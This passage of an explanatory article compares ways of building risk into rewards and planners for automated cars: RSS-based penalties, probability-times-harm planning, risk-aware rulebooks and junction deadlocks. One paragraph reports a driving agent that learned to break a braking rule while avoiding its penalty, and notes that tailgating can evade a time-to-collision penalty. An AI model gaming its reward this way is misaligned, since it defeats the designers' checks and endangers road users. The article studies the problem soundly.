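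For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 4 m/s, the RSS clearance is about 5.7 metres. If the obstacle is straight ahead and the sideways term is zero, the dynamic penalty is 0.06 at that distance, 0.41 at half that distance and 1 on contact. At 2 m/s, the penalty at the same halfway point is 0.05. The reward therefore distinguishes the two speeds before any collision, which a no-collision formula scored as −1 or 0 cannot do.

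For crossing vehicles, the researchers draw a circle around each one, assume that both accelerate as hard as they can, and calculate when the circles would touch. If that takes T seconds, the penalty is

$$-\log_{10}\left(\frac{T}{7}\right)$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. It is zero at 7 seconds or more, 0.30 at 3.5 seconds and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. So Abouelazm and colleagues also rely on time to collision for crossing traffic, although theirs is a two-dimensional version.

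None of this measures risk as probability multiplied by severity. The term does not include the probability of a collision, and severity is reflected only in the collision penalty, which rises with the car's speed.

### Fewer collisions, more cars off the road

The researchers trained cars at seven junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator and tested them at three others. One baseline reward covered traffic rules and progress, and a fuller one added driving style and comfort. Both penalized collisions and leaving the road. The table compares the fuller baseline with the same reward plus the risk term.

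| Traffic density | Risk term | Collided | Left the road | Reached goal | Share of route covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 35.5% | 0.2% | 64.0% | 72% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 19.6% | 7.3% | 73.1% | 79% |
| 0.75 | No | 53.9% | 0.1% | 45.5% | 60% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 30.5% | 8.9% | 60.6% | 71% |
| 1.0 | No | 62.7% | 0.0% | 36.3% | 52% |
| 1.0 | Yes | 38.8% | 12.8% | 48.4% | 63% |

The simpler baseline did worse still at the lowest density, with collisions in 42.5% of runs.

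On average, the risk term cut the collision rate by 21 percentage points, or about 42% of the baseline. The cars also got further along their routes, so they did not avoid crashes merely by standing still. But they left the road much more often, perhaps because moving sideways away from another vehicle lowers the risk penalty. If both kinds of failure count, the improvement shrinks to about 11.5 points.

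The comparison shows that warning a system of danger in advance helps it learn, although a car that crashes in a fifth of its drives is far from roadworthy. The experiment provides little evidence about traffic rules because there were no red lights, and with a top speed of 6 m/s (about 13 mph), the cars probably had few chances to speed.

The term would not help with a child hidden behind a parked car either. With the published settings, a parked car one metre to the side incurs almost no penalty at any speed, and an undetected child incurs none. To slow down there, the car needs to estimate how likely someone is to emerge.

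### Probability times harm

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) comes closer to measuring risk itself. Its planner compares possible trajectories while the vehicle is driving, but a training reward could use the same measure of risk.

For each trajectory, a neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain those predictions are. From this the planner calculates the probability p of hitting each of them. It then estimates the harm H from the change in speed that each party would undergo:

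$$\Delta v_A=v_{rel}\,\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{area}}}$$

The masses are m_A and m_B, and v_rel is the relative speed of the two parties, which depends on both speeds and the angle between their directions. The researchers fitted the constants to American crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, so that H reflects the chance of serious injury. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 30 kg child at 25 mph, the child's speed changes by about 11 m/s and the car's by 0.2 m/s, so the formula assigns far more harm to the child.

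Each road user's risk is the highest value of p × H, the probability of a collision times its harm, along the trajectory. The planner adds up penalties for the average risk, the inequality between people's risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, and it also weighs comfort and progress. It rejects any trajectory above a maximum acceptable risk if a better one is available. Geisslinger and colleagues leave that maximum and the weights to public debate.

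In 2,000 simulated scenarios, this planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than a version that accounted for only its own car. Its advantage was smaller when the researchers counted the harm from simulated accidents. They attribute the difference to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The simulated road users also did not react to the car.

To account for responsibility, the planner gives less weight to the risk faced by someone who breaks a traffic rule, although it never ignores that risk completely. A child who steps out illegally might therefore receive less protection than one on a crossing, which is hard to reconcile with the special care that German law requires towards children. The researchers did not test this weighting.

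Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, make a different criticism, that the planner uses only the automated car's own uncertainty, although a driver with that car in a blind spot knows much less about what it will do. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a car that minimised risk from its own viewpoint with one that also considered how uncertain others were about it. The second car accepted 7 to 9% more risk for itself and reduced the risk for others by 8 to 22%. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, so these figures are better evidence that the viewpoint matters than of how much real traffic would benefit.

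### Slowing down can raise the estimated risk

Engineers can also attach a risk estimate to each rule. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, ranks rules by priority, as Halder and colleagues do, but allows some rules to be incomparable. Each rule has a violation score, which can come from a temporal-logic formula or something else, such as impact speed. Since nobody knows in advance what other road users will do, the score r is uncertain. The planner summarises it with a risk measure ρ, such as the average or the worst case, and penalises only the excess over a threshold γ:

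$$r_{risk}(\tau)=\max\{\rho(r_\tau)-\gamma,\,0\}$$

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 m/s has pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. A few might step out whatever the car does, but others would step out only if they thought it was braking to let them cross. The top rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, and its score is the square of the impact speed.

| Option | Chance that someone steps out | Score if they do | Expected score |
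|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Brake gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Hold speed and move over 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Gentle braking makes an impact less severe but ten times as likely, so its expected score is nearly eight times that of holding speed.

The best option depends on the risk measure. If a 0.1% chance of collision is acceptable, the car should hold its speed. If the expected score must be zero, it should stop or move over. If only the worst case counts, with a threshold between 175 and 225, it should brake gently.

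### The case against relying on risk alone

The probabilities in that example are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. Wongpiromsarn assumes that 90 people in 10,000 would step out because the car braked gently. If the true number were below about 3 in 10,000, gentle braking would have a lower expected score than holding speed. Estimating such a number for every kind of street and pedestrian would take a lot of data.

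The probability of a rare event is especially hard to estimate. Engineers need roughly 100 occurrences to estimate a probability to within about 20% either way. If a child steps out on one pass in 10,000, they need a million passes, and severe crashes are far rarer, as Waymo's record shows. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists sparse rewards among the field's persistent problems. Engineers therefore substitute more frequent events, such as close passes, but a system can then learn to improve its score on the substitute without becoming safer.

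*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework* at first penalised the car if it failed to brake within a set distance of a red light or pedestrian crossing. When the distance was large, the car stopped too early, and when it was smaller, the car learned to break the rule without incurring the penalty. Placing an imaginary stationary vehicle at the stop line solved the problem. A car could also avoid a penalty based on time to collision while tailgating, because matching the speed of the car in front keeps that time infinite.

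Another problem with a weighted sum is that enough progress can outweigh almost any risk. In Abouelazm and colleagues' reward, when the car is 2.8 metres from the obstacle, driving at 2 m/s instead of 4 m/s reduces its risk penalty by 0.18 points in that step. But the car also earns 0.33 fewer points for progress and loses 0.06 for missing its desired speed. Driving faster therefore earns more reward in that step, and braking is worthwhile only because it can avoid larger penalties later.

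In *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty*, Manas and Paschke (2026) measured the collisions and rule violations that this trade can cause, testing each planner in 300 simulated drives. One planner, which treated distance from other vehicles purely as a penalty, collided in 3.0% of drives and broke a rule in 6.7%. On a difficult left turn, it reached its goal every time but collided in 18% of drives. A planner that made a minimum distance compulsory and kept the penalties as preferences above it had no collisions or violations in its 300 drives, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.3%. The protection also depends on the predictions, because a pedestrian the software has not predicted imposes no constraint.

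Halder and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can never make some reasonable compromises optimal, however carefully the weights are tuned. For example, a cautious plan might have no progress and no risk, a middle plan 5 units of progress and 6 of risk, and a fast plan 10 of each. Someone willing to accept up to 6 units of risk would choose the middle plan, but no weight on risk gives that plan the highest score.

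### Two cars at a junction

Even accurate risk estimates would not determine who should go first. Suppose two identical automated cars reach an unmarked junction at the same moment. If each minimises only its own risk, both wait indefinitely. If the reward also penalises delay, each will go once it estimates that the other is likely enough to stay put. Because the cars are identical, both draw that conclusion from the other's hesitation at the same time, and both go.

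*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) describes a simulation in which eight cars approached a symmetrical junction at once. All eight stopped and needed a separate procedure to start moving again. According to *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019), deterministic choices alone cannot prevent such deadlocks. In its simulations, a car that may break the deadlock moves with a probability of 0.25 at each step. If two cars did this independently, both would move in one of every seven steps in which at least one moved.

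Better predictions of the other car would not necessarily help. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (2018) shows that a two-car junction can have several equilibria, outcomes where neither car would gain by changing only its own choice. Either car could sensibly go first, and if the two cars plan for different equilibria, the result may not be an equilibrium they planned for.

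A rule such as priority to the right selects one outcome, and so does a traffic light. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) uses the traffic light to illustrate how a shared signal can coordinate two drivers. Neither driver gains by ignoring the light as long as the other obeys it.

Sometimes it hardly matters which rule people follow, as long as they all follow the same one. *Flow improvement caused by agents who ignore traffic rules* (2009) describes a game in which two people who meet head-on avoid a collision if both step left or both step right. Similarly, a driver cannot tell which side of the road is safer without knowing which side others use.

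Risk estimates depend partly on traffic rules, because rules make other drivers predictable, but the rules don't settle every case. If four cars arrive at a junction together under priority to the right, each must give way to the car on its right, so none can go. *A-DRIVE* (2022), a system for connected cars, uses random numbers to break the deadlock when all the cars are still waiting outside the junction.

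### When rules could replace a measure of risk

A reward based on rules could still be enough if it ranked trajectories in the same order as risk. Write the risk of a trajectory τ as a sum over hazards, and the penalty for breaking rules as a weighted sum of violation scores:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_h R_h(\tau),\qquad V(\tau)=\sum_k w_k\,v_k(\tau)$$

With suitable weights, V ranks trajectories exactly as R does under these conditions:

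- **Tracking:** each violation score is proportional to the expected harm from its hazard, even among trajectories that a yes-or-no check would pass.
- **Coverage:** every hazard has a rule.
- **Bounded behaviour:** other road users stay within the limits that the rules assume, so that the same score always corresponds to the same expected harm.

These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary for a car that never breaks a rule. If every rule-compliant trajectory were equally safe, a reward that scored them all the same would do no harm. RSS is designed to achieve something like this, but its proof also requires other drivers to stay within assumed limits.

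All three conditions fail on public roads. Tracking fails in both directions, since the motorway cut-in can end in a crash without any of the nine rules being broken, while crossing a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist breaks a rule but reduces the expected harm. Coverage failed in San Francisco, where no rule required the robotaxi to slow down for a collision in the next lane. Other road users also often break the rules, as Waymo's early record shows.

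Krasowski and Althoff's ships came much closer to meeting the conditions because each had only one other vessel to avoid and an emergency rule for whatever the ordinary rules missed, but street traffic is rarely that simple.

Engineers could satisfy all three conditions by adding a rule that limits expected harm and using the expected harm as the rule's violation score. But the car would then need a risk estimate to follow the rule. An automated driver on public streets therefore needs a measure of risk, although it doesn't have to use it for every decision.

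### Rules as limits, or risk first

One way to combine traffic rules with a risk term is to treat the rules as limits and minimise risk within them. This suits speed limits, because a slower speed is nearly always legal too. Suppose a car may not exceed 25 mph and must keep its expected number of pedestrian collisions below one per million passes. It can drive at 25 if the chance that someone steps out too close for it to stop is one in ten million, but it has to slow down if the chance is one in ten thousand. An inspector can check from the car's records whether it obeyed the speed limit, without trusting its risk estimate.

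The disadvantage is that a car may be unable to break a rule when it should. If the car can never cross the solid line, it has to hit the fallen cyclist. Manas and Paschke avoid this by making only the minimum distance and the speed limit compulsory. Their planner penalizes breaking the rules on yielding and overtaking but does not forbid it. It must still keep the minimum distance when it yields.

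The alternative is to put risk first and obey the other rules by default. Wongpiromsarn's method can do this, as can the ranked rules that Chang and colleagues use, where a rule's weight doubles for each rule ranked below it. With four rules in strict order and collisions ranked first, a collision has a weight of 8, more than the other three violations combined (4 + 2 + 1). But this score counts only violations that have already happened, so a planner also needs to estimate how likely a collision is.

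A risk-first design also needs a threshold, so that the car stays in its lane unless doing so is too dangerous. Without one, the car would cross a solid line for even the smallest reduction in risk, and other drivers could no longer predict what it would do. With a threshold, however, an inspector has to examine the risk estimate to decide whether a breach was justified, and a manufacturer could excuse many breaches by exaggerating the danger of obeying the rule.

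One car can use both designs. Speed limits can set the maximum speed, and risk can determine how far below it the car drives. Other drivers rely on rules about priority, signals and lane use to decide when to go, so the car can follow these rules by default and break them only when obeying them would be clearly more dangerous.
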